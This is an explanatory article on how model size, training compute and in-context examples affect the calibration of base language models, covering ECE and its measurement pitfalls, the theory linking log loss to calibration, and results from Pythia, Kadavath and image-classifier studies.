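# How model size, training compute and in-context examples change the calibration of base language models

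## What does it mean for a base model to be calibrated?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", it might give 0.80 to "Paris", 0.03 to "a", and divide the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the model is right. When a calibrated model gives its first choice a probability of 0.80, that choice is right about 80% of the time. Weather forecasters applied this standard to their chances of rain long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 ways to measure how far a set of predictions falls short of it.

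A base model is a language model whose only training is pretraining. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the network to put more probability on the token that actually came next in real text. It does this by lowering the log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the network gave it 0.01. There are reasons to expect that lowering this loss also produces calibration, but the definition of calibration does not depend on them. Developers usually follow pretraining with post-training (instruction tuning, preference tuning or reinforcement learning), which changes the probabilities, so results about a chatbot do not carry over to its base model.

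A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The length of pretraining is the number of tokens the network processes. Together they give the pretraining compute, the count of arithmetic operations:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The network uses roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied four base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, all pretrained on 850 billion tokens. By the formula, training the smallest took about 4 × 10²¹ operations and the largest about 2.7 × 10²³. Because the token count is fixed, compute rises in proportion to size, so comparing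 these four models cannot show which of the two matters.

Checkpoints help to separate the effect of model size from the effect of training. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training, so a series of them shows one model of fixed size at different amounts of training. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used the Pythia family of open models, which comes in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, and each has 154 public checkpoints.

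Base models have not been trained to follow instructions, so researchers often use examples to show what kind of answer they want. A k-shot prompt places k example questions, each with its answer, before the question of interest. Five-shot prompts are common, and a zero-shot prompt contains no examples. The examples are part of the text the model continues and do not change its parameters.

### The definition and a worked example

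Take a set of questions and record, for each, the model's top answer and its confidence, meaning the probability it gave to that answer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated when

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where Ŷ is the top answer, Y the correct answer and P̂ the confidence. In words: among the answers given confidence p, a share p are right. A model is overconfident where its confidence lies above its accuracy, and underconfident where it lies below.

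Calibration is defined only for a collection of answers. A single answer is right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.70 in it is always off by 0.30 or 0.70. Calibration therefore depends on the set of questions as well as the model. The same model could be calibrated on trivia and badly overconfident on algebra.

In practice hardly any two confidences are exactly equal, so nobody can compute the left-hand side directly. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and to compare, within each bin, the mean confidence with the accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

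$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\, \left| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \right|$$

Here n is the number of answers, n_m the number in bin m, and acc_m and conf_m that bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Twelve invented answers show the arithmetic, with bins that cut the range from 0 to 1 into equal thirds:

| Bin | Confidences (✓ right, ✗ wrong) | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
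| 0 to 0.33 | 0.28 ✗, 0.32 ✓ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.40 ✗, 0.48 ✓, 0.52 ✗, 0.60 ✓ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 0.82 ✓, 0.86 ✓, 0.90 ✗, 0.92 ✓, 0.94 ✗, 0.96 ✓ | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The ECE is (2 × 0.20 + 4 × 0 + 6 × 0.233) / 12 = 0.15, so confidence and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points on average.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration is the diagonal line. In the example, the point (0.30, 0.50) lies above the diagonal because the model is underconfident there, (0.50, 0.50) lies on it, and (0.90, 0.67) lies well below it because the model is overconfident. The diagram shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident in each bin, which ECE does not, but it doesn't show how many answers each point represents. The axes are worth checking, because *A Survey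 of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes the diagram the other way round, with overconfidence above the diagonal.

### Choices that change the number

The figure of 0.15 depends on the bins as well as on the model. The example uses equal-width bins, which can hold very uneven numbers of answers. Equal-count bins each hold the same number, and three bins of four answers give the same twelve predictions an ECE of 0.20. A single bin gives 0.08, because underconfidence in the low-confidence answers offsets some of the overconfidence in the high-confidence ones. Twelve bins, one for each answer, give 0.42. With ten thousand answers the spread would be much narrower, but the choice of bins would still affect the ECE.

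Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel and leave an error near zero. Narrow bins can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated because each bin holds few answers. If a perfectly calibrated model has 20 answers at confidence 0.70 in a bin, chance alone will put the bin's accuracy about 0.08 away from 0.70 on average, and these gaps don't cancel across bins because ECE takes absolute values. With 2,000 answers in the bin, the expected gap is about 0.008.

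Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulation. They generated answers from a perfectly calibrated model and computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins, a million times over. The ECE was systematically above zero, though the true error was zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to tell a good model from a very good one. Equal-count bins had lower bias than equal-width bins, and the best number of bins grew with the number of answers. A study with a small test set will therefore tend to report a higher ECE than a study with a large one, even for the same model.

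Calibration error also depends on which probabilities are counted. A model that answers a four-option question gives four probabilities, and one can bin all of them or only the largest. Kadavath and colleagues draw their reliability diagrams from all options but compute ECE from top answers alone, and they note that the top-answer version gives the larger number. This is expected because many of the other options have probabilities close to zero and are almost never right, so their small gaps lower the average. In Lane's extreme example, a probability of 0.001 for something that happens 1% of the time is wrong by a factor of ten but adds less than 0.01 to the ECE.

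One can also compute the error separately for each possible label and then average. Nixon and colleagues did this for an ImageNet classifier whose probabilities they had already corrected with a standard method. Its ordinary ECE was 0.015, but the label-by-label version on the same predictions was 0.181. Another variant squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which penalises large gaps more heavily and would raise the error in the twelve-answer example from 0.15 to 0.18.

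Tiny changes in a model's predictions can also produce large changes in its ECE, even with unlimited data and no binning. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to every answer, and half the answers are right. It is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. Now suppose it gives 0.499 to the right answers and 0.501 to the wrong ones. Nobody using the model would notice the change, but the exact ECE jumps to about 0.5, because accuracy is now 100% at 0.499 and 0% at 0.501. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists this discontinuity and the difficulty of estimating ECE efficiently among the measure's main defects.

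Smoothed ECE addresses both problems by replacing the bins with a moving average that gives more weight to answers with similar confidence. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) describes this approach for the reliability diagram. It estimates the accuracy at confidence t by averaging over answers with bell-shaped weights centred on t, so no answer can jump across a bin boundary. The calibration error is then the average of the smoothed gaps between confidence and accuracy. Someone must still choose the width of the bell. For a closely related smoothed measure, *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proves that the expected estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nσ), where n is the number of answers and σ is the smoothing width. Wider smoothing therefore makes the estimate more stable, but it also hides more of the detail in how calibration varies with confidence.

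### What ECE leaves out

A forecaster who knows that a model gets 7 of the 12 example questions right can state a confidence of 7/12, or about 0.58, for every answer. All the answers then fall in one bin, mean confidence equals accuracy, and the ECE is zero. Lane lists this first among the measure's disadvantages. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but stating the same confidence for every answer doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

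The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the worked example there are 7 × 5 = 35 such pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.60. The constant forecaster ties on every pair, so its AUC is 0.50, which is chance. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1.

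AUC, in turn, does not measure calibration. Halving all twelve confidences preserves their order, so the AUC stays at 0.60, but the ECE, with the same three bins, rises from 0.15 to 0.25. One model can be better calibrated than another and still be worse at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome,

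$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2,$$

where c_i is the confidence in answer i and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and stating 0.5 every time earns 0.25. The twelve answers score 0.26, slightly worse than that, and the two confident mistakes at 0.90 and 0.94 account for more than half of the total. The constant forecaster scores 0.24. So here a forecaster with no discrimination beats a model with a little, because the model pays so heavily for its overconfidence. Statisticians can split the score into parts that separate the two effects. Some authors also apply the formula to every option rather than only the top answer, and older definitions run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so Brier scores need the same care as ECE when they come from different places.

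Accuracy itself puts a ceiling on part of the ECE. Divide the sum into the bins where the model is overconfident and the bins where it is underconfident. An overconfident bin contributes

$$\frac{n_m}{n}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m) \;\le\; \frac{n_m}{n}(1 - \text{acc}_m),$$

because no confidence can exceed 1. The right-hand side is the share of all answers that are wrong and lie in that bin. Adding up over the overconfident bins cannot give more than the share of all answers that are wrong, so

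overconfident part of ECE ≤ 1 − accuracy.

The overconfident part of ECE cannot exceed the model's error rate, and it reaches this ceiling when the model puts probability 1 on every top answer. In the worked example, the overconfident part is 1.4/12, or 0.12, and the ceiling is 5/12, or 0.42. The ceiling is 0.10 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.70 for one that is right 30% of the time, so ECE can fall between a weak model and a strong one partly because the ceiling is lower. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw this limit as a dashed line on their plots of calibration error against accuracy. The underconfident part of ECE cannot exceed accuracy, which hardly restricts a strong model.

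### Where the confidence comes from

All of this assumes a list of confidences. But a base model produces only next-token probabilities, and there are several ways to turn these into a confidence in an answer.

The simplest method uses multiple-choice questions. The prompt gives the question, then lists the options, each with a letter in front of it, and stops where the answer should begin. The model's probabilities for the tokens "A", "B", "C" and so on are its probabilities for the options. Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial that the prompt lists the options before the model answers. Otherwise, the probability of one answer is split among its paraphrases ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"), and no single figure represents the answer. However, listing the options makes the model's confidence relative to them, so a high probability on "B" may only mean that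 the other options are worse. The same paper also applies the format to the model's own output, by showing the model an answer it produced earlier and reading the probability of the letter that stands for "True".

A second way to measure calibration uses ordinary text instead of questions. Zhu and colleagues cut a passage at a random position and look at the token the model considers most likely to come next. The probability of that token is the model's confidence, and the prediction counts as right if the token matches the original. This method is the closest to the pretraining task, and text is so plentiful that they could use 100,000 samples. But a prediction can be marked wrong without being factually wrong. If the passage reads "The capital of France is a city of two million people" and is cut after "is", a model that predicts "Paris" is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues also use a variant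 closer to factual knowledge, in which they test only the first token of names and other entities in Wikipedia text.

For open questions with free-form answers, researchers can estimate a model's confidence by sampling. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and group the answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The semantic confidence is the largest group's share of the answers, so if 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.065. The prediction counts as right if the largest group matches the reference answer. For full-sentence answers and for trivia, the grouping also depends on a second language model, which extracts short answers and decides which are equivalent.

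This last definition scores the most common answer among the samples, which can be right more often than any single sample. If the correct answer gets only 40% of the samples on every question but is always the most common, accuracy is 100% and confidence is 40%. The model then counts as severely underconfident, even though a single sampled answer would be right 40% of the time, which matches its confidence.

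A model can also be asked to state its confidence in words, which Geng and colleagues class separately from methods that use token probabilities or agreement among samples. When a model writes "I am 85% sure", the 85 is generated text and need not match the probability the model gave to its answer. Their survey reports that the two often differ in practice. A model could be well calibrated in its token probabilities and poorly calibrated in its stated confidence, or the reverse, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

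The three studies that supply many of the measurements on base models differ on nearly every choice described above:

| | Kadavath and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Nakkiran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of confidence | Option letters | Next token of real text; option letters | Share of 50 sampled answers |
| Calibration error | 10 equal-count bins | 10 equal-width bins | Smoothed, width 0.05 |
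| Examples in prompt | Zero-shot and few-shot | None for text; five for multiple choice | Five |
| Test material | Multiple-choice collections | Web and Wikipedia text; exam questions | Trivia, factual and mathematics questions |

Nakkiran and colleagues chose their fixed smoothing width partly so that the result would behave like ECE with bins of width 0.05, which makes it easier to compare with other studies. Still, an ECE of 0.05 in one column and 0.10 in another does not show that the first model is better calibrated. Comparisons within a study are much safer because the questions, prompt and formula stay fixed while the model changes, but they can still depend on which formula is used. When Nixon and colleagues ranked ten image classifiers per dataset by different versions of calibration error, the rankings agreed only moderately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with average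 correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6, and less on the handwritten digits of MNIST, at 0.1 to 0.35. Those ten models shared one architecture and may have had similar calibration. A large difference between a small and a large language model should survive a change of formula more easily than a difference of one or two points.

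## Why would next-token training produce calibration?

Pretraining minimises log loss, and the formula for log loss contains no term for calibration. But a miscalibrated model can always lower its log loss with a simple correction. Suppose a model has a confidence of 70% on a large set of questions and gets 60% of them right. It could multiply the probability of its top answer by 6/7, which takes it from 0.70 to 0.60, and multiply the probability of every other answer by 4/3, which takes their total from 0.30 to 0.40. On the 60% of questions where the top answer is right, the loss rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154. On the other 40% it falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The average saving per question is

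$$0.4 \times 0.288 - 0.6 \times 0.154 \approx 0.023.$$

If the loss counts only whether the top answer is right, lowering the model's confidence by the same amount on every answer reduces it from 0.696 to 0.673. This correction doesn't require identifying which answers are wrong.

Moving to exactly 60% also gives the lowest loss of any correction of this kind. If a share p of the answers is right and the model gives them all confidence q, the average loss is −p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q), which is lowest at q = p. A loss with this property is called proper, and the Brier score is another example. Accuracy stays the same because the correction does not change the top answer, so a model trained for accuracy alone would gain nothing from the correction.

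The reduction in log loss from correcting miscalibration shrinks roughly with the square of the error. If a model is 60% accurate, correcting its confidence from 65% to 60% could reduce the loss by about 0.005 nats per question, while correcting it from 62% could reduce the loss by less than 0.001. Log loss therefore puts strong pressure on large miscalibration but very little on an error of a percentage point or two.

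### Calibration without good predictions

An older and simpler argument for expecting calibration applies only to the predictor with the lowest possible log loss. That predictor gives the true probabilities, which are calibrated, but no language model is anywhere near that optimum. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the argument fails short of the optimum, even for logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data with two classes. In the paper's example, half of the points belong to class 0 and lie evenly between −3 and 1, and half belong to class 1 and lie evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, exactly 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. An S-shaped curve cannot follow those steps, and the one with the lowest log loss is overconfident near the edges of the middle region, although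 a constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated.

Logistic regression ends up miscalibrated because it can't represent the correction it needs. Błasiok and colleagues show more generally that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its confidences (such as changing every 0.70 to 0.60 and every 0.90 to 0.85) would lower a proper loss. The relabelling that gives the lowest loss replaces each confidence with the actual accuracy at that confidence. This lowers the loss of a miscalibrated predictor but leaves a calibrated one unchanged, because its confidences already equal those accuracies. A perfectly calibrated predictor can still be far from the lowest possible loss.

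### The equivalence theorem for language models

A classifier outputs its confidence directly, so relabelling it is easy to picture. A language model's confidence in an answer is spread over many possible strings. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the condition to this case. They start with a rule that sorts every possible output into groups. The rule might group by meaning, by option letter, or by anything else. The top group is the one with the most total probability, and that total is the confidence, c. A correction then takes the form

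$$p'(z) \propto \begin{cases} p(z)\, e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if string } z \text{ is in the top group} \\ p(z) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where τ is any function that assigns each confidence level a number from −1 to 1. The correction from 70% to 60% uses τ(0.70) = −0.44. A model is *locally loss-optimal* for this grouping if no choice of τ lowers its expected log loss.

The theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated for a grouping if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for that grouping. It holds for any model, any grouping and any set of questions with reference answers. The main step in the proof is to apply a small fraction ε of a correction and see how fast the loss changes:

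$$\left.\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = \mathbb{E}\big[\tau(c)\,(c - y)\big],$$

where y is 1 if the reference answer is in the top group and 0 otherwise. This rate is zero for every τ exactly when c equals the average of y at every confidence level, which is the definition of calibration. Because log loss is convex in these corrections, a larger step cannot help when a small one does not.

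Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so an approximate version of the result is more useful. Nakkiran and colleagues prove one for all proper losses. For log loss, it implies that if the best available correction lowers the loss by g per question, the calibration error is at most √(g/2). (This version allows |τ| to be somewhat greater than 1.) In the first example, the correction lowers the loss by 0.023, so the bound is 0.11, just above the true error of 0.10. If no available correction could lower a model's loss by more than 0.001, its calibration error would be at most 0.022.

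### Which steps are proved

The theorem implies that whether a model is calibrated depends on whether pretraining has already made these corrections. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a chain of claims to explain why it would have, and they call the whole chain a conjecture.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict how its own answers will be distributed, the corrections are easy for it to learn | Partly supported: they are easy to represent |
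| If a correction is easy to learn, pretraining has already made it | Assumed, with a proof of a related result |
| If no correction would lower the loss, the model is calibrated | Proved |

The claim about prediction comes from the way language models write. To lower the total probability of all answers that mean "Canberra", a model must change its probabilities one token at a time, starting with the first. The proof shows that this takes a simple adjustment. Each candidate token's probability is multiplied by

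$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\, g,$$

where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the top group if that token comes next, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Say 70% of a model's answers to a question about Australia's capital mean "Canberra", and the target is 60%. Then e^τ is 0.643. If the first token is "Canberra", g is about 1 and the factor is 0.643. If it is "Sydney", g is about 0 and the factor is 1. An opening such as "The" leaves the answer undecided, so g stays at 0.70 and the factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "Canberra" has 6/7 of its old probability, "Sydney" has 4/3, and "The" is unchanged.

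A small circuit can compute this correction if it has access to g. The hard part is obtaining g, which requires predicting, before the model generates any of the answer, which meaning its answers will favour and how strongly. Gradient descent also might not find the circuit, even though it is small.

The argument depends most on the assumption that pretraining leaves no easy correction unmade. This is plausible, since developers spend enormous amounts of compute to lower the loss by small amounts. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest formal result. It considers the network with the lowest loss among all networks of n nodes. If a network of k nodes could detect miscalibration in it, adding about k nodes to the predictor would repair the error and lower the loss. The best network of a given size can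 therefore have large errors of this kind only if a slightly larger network has noticeably lower loss. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, this can happen at no more than (k+2)/α sizes, where √α is the tolerated error. For k = 100 and a tolerated error of 0.05, the limit is 40,800 sizes. The result covers yes-or-no predictions and the best network that exists at each size. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues stress that it does not apply to the networks that gradient descent actually finds.

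### Can a model predict its own answers?

The condition requires only that the model can predict which answers it would give and how often, whether or not those answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues were therefore able to test it without an answer key. They used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. If an adapter this small can make the model output its final answers directly, the information about those answers must have been easy to extract.

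They tested the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Each model answered in three styles: a bare answer, a full sentence, and a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. For every question, they sampled 50 responses and extracted the final answers. They then trained an adapter to produce those answers directly from the question and tested it on 2,000 held-out questions. The score was the adapter's log loss minus the entropy of the model's own answers, which is the lowest loss any predictor of those answers could reach. A score of zero means the adapter exactly reproduced the distribution of the model's answers.

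Five models, each tested with three answer styles, gave 15 data points. Models whose answers the adapter predicted well were also well calibrated. Only the chain-of-thought runs and the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences had both large gaps and large calibration errors.

The result fits the theory, but fifteen points from one model family and one dataset are limited evidence. Most of the contrast comes from the chain-of-thought runs, and writing out reasoning changes more than how predictable the answer is. The 0.5-billion-parameter model is more informative, because it was among the high-error points when it answered in a sentence but not when it gave bare answers to the same questions. Putting the answer in a sentence adds no mathematics. The model only has to keep track of the coming answer while it writes other words, and the smallest model apparently could not do that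 well enough.

Chain of thought breaks the condition because, on a hard problem, the model doesn't have the answer until it has worked through the steps. Suppose 60% of its solutions would end in 72, and 72 is nearly always right when it is the most common result. Raising that share would lower the loss, but to do so the model would have to make reasoning that leads to 72 more likely from the first token, before it has computed 72. By the time it has computed the answer, the reasoning is already written and the final token is close to certain. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, base models with chain of thought were underconfident on mathematics in this way. The most common answer was almost always right on GSM8K, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. The same models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer at once, so the subject itself was not the cause.

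### What the theory implies about size

The equivalence theorem does not involve parameter count, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that their predictions do not explicitly depend on scale. A small model with no easy corrections left to make should be calibrated, however little it has learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument with a single correction, which rescales the probabilities of all responses above one probability threshold. They observe that a model giving equal probability to every possible response would satisfy their weaker form of calibration without having learned anything about the language.

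On this view, larger models improve in discrimination rather than calibration. Suppose a small model has 60% confidence on every question and is right on 60% of them. A larger model can tell that half of the questions are easy and half are hard. It has 90% confidence on the easy half and 30% on the hard half, and it is right at those rates. Both models are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate. If log loss is computed only on whether the top answer is right, it is 0.673 for the small model and 0.468 for the larger one. That difference is about nine times the loss that a ten-point error in confidence would add to the small model. Log loss can therefore fall steadily with size while calibration stays the same.

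Size can still matter indirectly. How easy a correction is to learn depends on the model, as the 0.5-billion model's trouble with sentences suggests. The theorem on optimal networks also leaves room for size to matter. It allows up to 40,800 exceptions, which are a negligible share of the sizes up to many millions of nodes but could include every network with fewer than 40,800 nodes.

A model could be calibrated on its training data as a whole but miscalibrated on algebra and trivia separately, if its errors on the two cancel out. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model will be calibrated on each kind of question only if it can easily tell which kind it has been given. They think this holds for their test sets, which look very different from one another. A larger model might well be better at recognising finer divisions. The theory therefore predicts no general trend in calibration with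 size, but it allows for small models to be miscalibrated on particular formats and topics. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend when they measured calibration on sampled answers, whereas studies of multiple-choice questions do find that calibration improves with size.

### Where the guarantee stops

The argument strictly covers only questions drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Nobody pretrains a model on GSM8K alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume that pretraining text is broad enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each test set. This assumption is reasonable for trivia in a familiar format but less reasonable for an unusual prompt.

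The reference answers must also resemble the answers in the training text. If 70% of the passages that answer some question repeat a myth, a model that gives the myth a probability of 0.70 has matched its training data but will be confidently wrong on a test that marks the myth as false. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore exclude TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, from their guarantee.

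Supervised fine-tuning on example answers still uses log loss, but reinforcement learning and preference tuning do not, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration from them. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral-7B model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had preference tuning.

Even for a base model on familiar text, low log loss does not guarantee every kind of calibration. Calibrating the probability of every possible answer, not just the top one, requires a set of corrections too large for a model to learn. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) found that in models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the randomness of long generated text drifts away from what log loss on human text would imply.

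### Why image classifiers behave differently

Developers also train image classifiers on log loss, but Guo and colleagues found that these classifiers were badly overconfident. In their experiments, calibration error grew as they made the networks deeper and wider, which looks like direct evidence against the theory that training on log loss produces calibration.

Training lowers the loss on the training set, but a model is calibrated on new data only if no correction to its probabilities would lower its loss on that new data. When a network goes over a small dataset many times, its training loss can keep falling while its calibration on new data gets worse. Once it classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) points out that this loss reaches its minimum only when every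 training label has probability 1, which would take infinitely large weights. Guo and colleagues saw the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same images got worse. People who want accuracy have good reason to continue training at that point, even though it makes calibration worse.

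Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, isolated the effect of repeating training data by training two image networks of the same kind to tell cars from trucks. One was trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times, and the other was trained on new images throughout. The network with new images kept its calibration error on test data at or below about 0.05, even early on when it still made many mistakes. The network with repeated images was also well calibrated at first, but it grew overconfident until its calibration error on test images was close to its error rate, which is the maximum for an overconfident model. Its calibration error on the training images went to zero. In experiments across several architectures, the gap in calibration error between training and test data stayed below the gap in error rate, though this has not been proven to hold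 in general.

Language model pretraining is much closer to the case with new images. Many models see most of their text only once, so their loss on training text is nearly the same as their loss on new text. Developers also monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, which Nakkiran and colleagues regard as the main difference from image classifiers. On this account, the effect of size depends on the data. When there is plenty of new text, extra parameters should not make a model overconfident. With many passes over a small dataset, a larger model can memorise more, and its calibration should get worse, as it did in Guo and colleagues' wider and deeper networks.

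## Does calibration improve with parameter count?

In image classifiers, by contrast, Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that calibration worsened as networks grew. They trained ResNets, a standard design, on CIFAR-100 and varied depth and width separately. In one series they kept 64 filters (small pattern detectors) in every layer and added layers, and in the other they kept 14 layers and added filters. ECE rose substantially in both series, and even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

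Guo and colleagues also compared networks of different designs. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer LeNet had an ECE of 4.85% and a 110-layer ResNet had 16.53%. They did not claim that capacity caused the difference, and the two networks differ in more than size. Calibration also got worse when they weakened the penalty on large weights or added batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale.

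| Network on CIFAR-100 | Layers | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| Wide ResNet | 32 | 15.0% | 2.32% |
| DenseNet | 40 | 10.37% | 1.18% |
| ResNet | 110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |

Temperature scaling, in the last column, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25. The top answer never changes. Guo and colleagues chose one T for each network by minimising log loss on held-out images.

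After this correction, the 110-layer ResNet has a lower ECE than LeNet. Most of the large network's error was therefore general overconfidence, which a single number could correct. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) studies classifiers with and without temperature scaling because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends. The main size comparisons for base language models use raw confidence, so a trend in their ECE could also come from differences in overall confidence.

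### Four models on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, the opposite of the 2017 trend, in their four base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They left out smaller models because these do poorly on many of the tests. They used every multiple-choice task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors, which supplied most of the questions. They also used four separate tests: MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects; TruthfulQA; QuALITY, which asks about long passages; and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning.

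All the questions took the lettered-option format, as in this invented example:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Choices:
 (A) Venus
 (B) Mercury
 (C) Mars
Answer:
```

BIG-bench's default format lists the options without letters, so the model has to write out its choice in full. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was worse in this format than with lettered options.

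In the lettered format, ECE on BIG-bench fell as the models grew, and a version of the error that squares the gaps before averaging showed much the same trend. The larger models were also well calibrated on the four separate tests, including LogiQA, which is hard for language models. These separate results matter because pooling many tasks could in principle hide errors that cancel. Larger models had earlier done worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but Kadavath and colleagues saw no such reversal when the prompt included the answer options.

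Accuracy and calibration also improved with size on a true-or-false version of BIG-bench. For each question, Kadavath and colleagues took the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, and asked the models separately whether each was true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident near 0 and 1. This exception is significant because people are most likely to act on an answer without checking it when the model's confidence is close to 1.

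Large models also became less well calibrated, and much less accurate, when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and putting 20 examples in the prompt did not help. Using "none of the above" correctly requires judging whether any of the other options is right, as well as which is best.

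A related test asked the models to judge answers they had written themselves. Larger models generally did better, but without examples in the prompt, the probability of "True" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. The Brier score, where lower is better, is a poor guide to the effect of size here. On programming problems, the smallest models' attempts almost always fail, so a model that gives every attempt a low probability scores very well. A model whose attempts succeed 2% of the time gets a Brier score of about 0.02 by always stating 0.02, while one whose attempts succeed half the time gets 0.25 by always stating 0.50. Both are perfectly calibrated and neither distinguishes correct attempts from failed ones, but the weaker model appears more than ten times better.

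All four models were trained on the same 850 billion tokens, so the largest used 65 times as much compute as the smallest. The comparison therefore does not show whether a small model trained for longer would have become as well calibrated as the largest. The 0.8-billion-parameter model would have needed about 55 trillion tokens to match the largest model's compute. It already had roughly 1,060 training tokens per parameter, against 16 for the largest, so too little text for its size cannot explain its worse calibration.

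*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced BIG-bench, had already reported that calibration improves with size. Kadavath and colleagues credit it with showing this on BIG-bench for a wide range of models. The two results share test questions but come from different models, so the trend is less likely to be specific to one developer's training recipe.

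### Eight Pythia models

Kadavath and colleagues tested only four model sizes, none below 0.8 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues tested all eight Pythia models, the largest of which has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest. These models share their training data, so differences in the data cannot explain a trend in calibration across sizes. However, training compute again rises with model size.

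On ordinary next-token prediction, ECE was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. The test passages came from held-out parts of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. The argument from log loss is strongest in this case, and Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation. They suggest that the pretraining text is so large and varied that a model can hardly become overconfident on common text.

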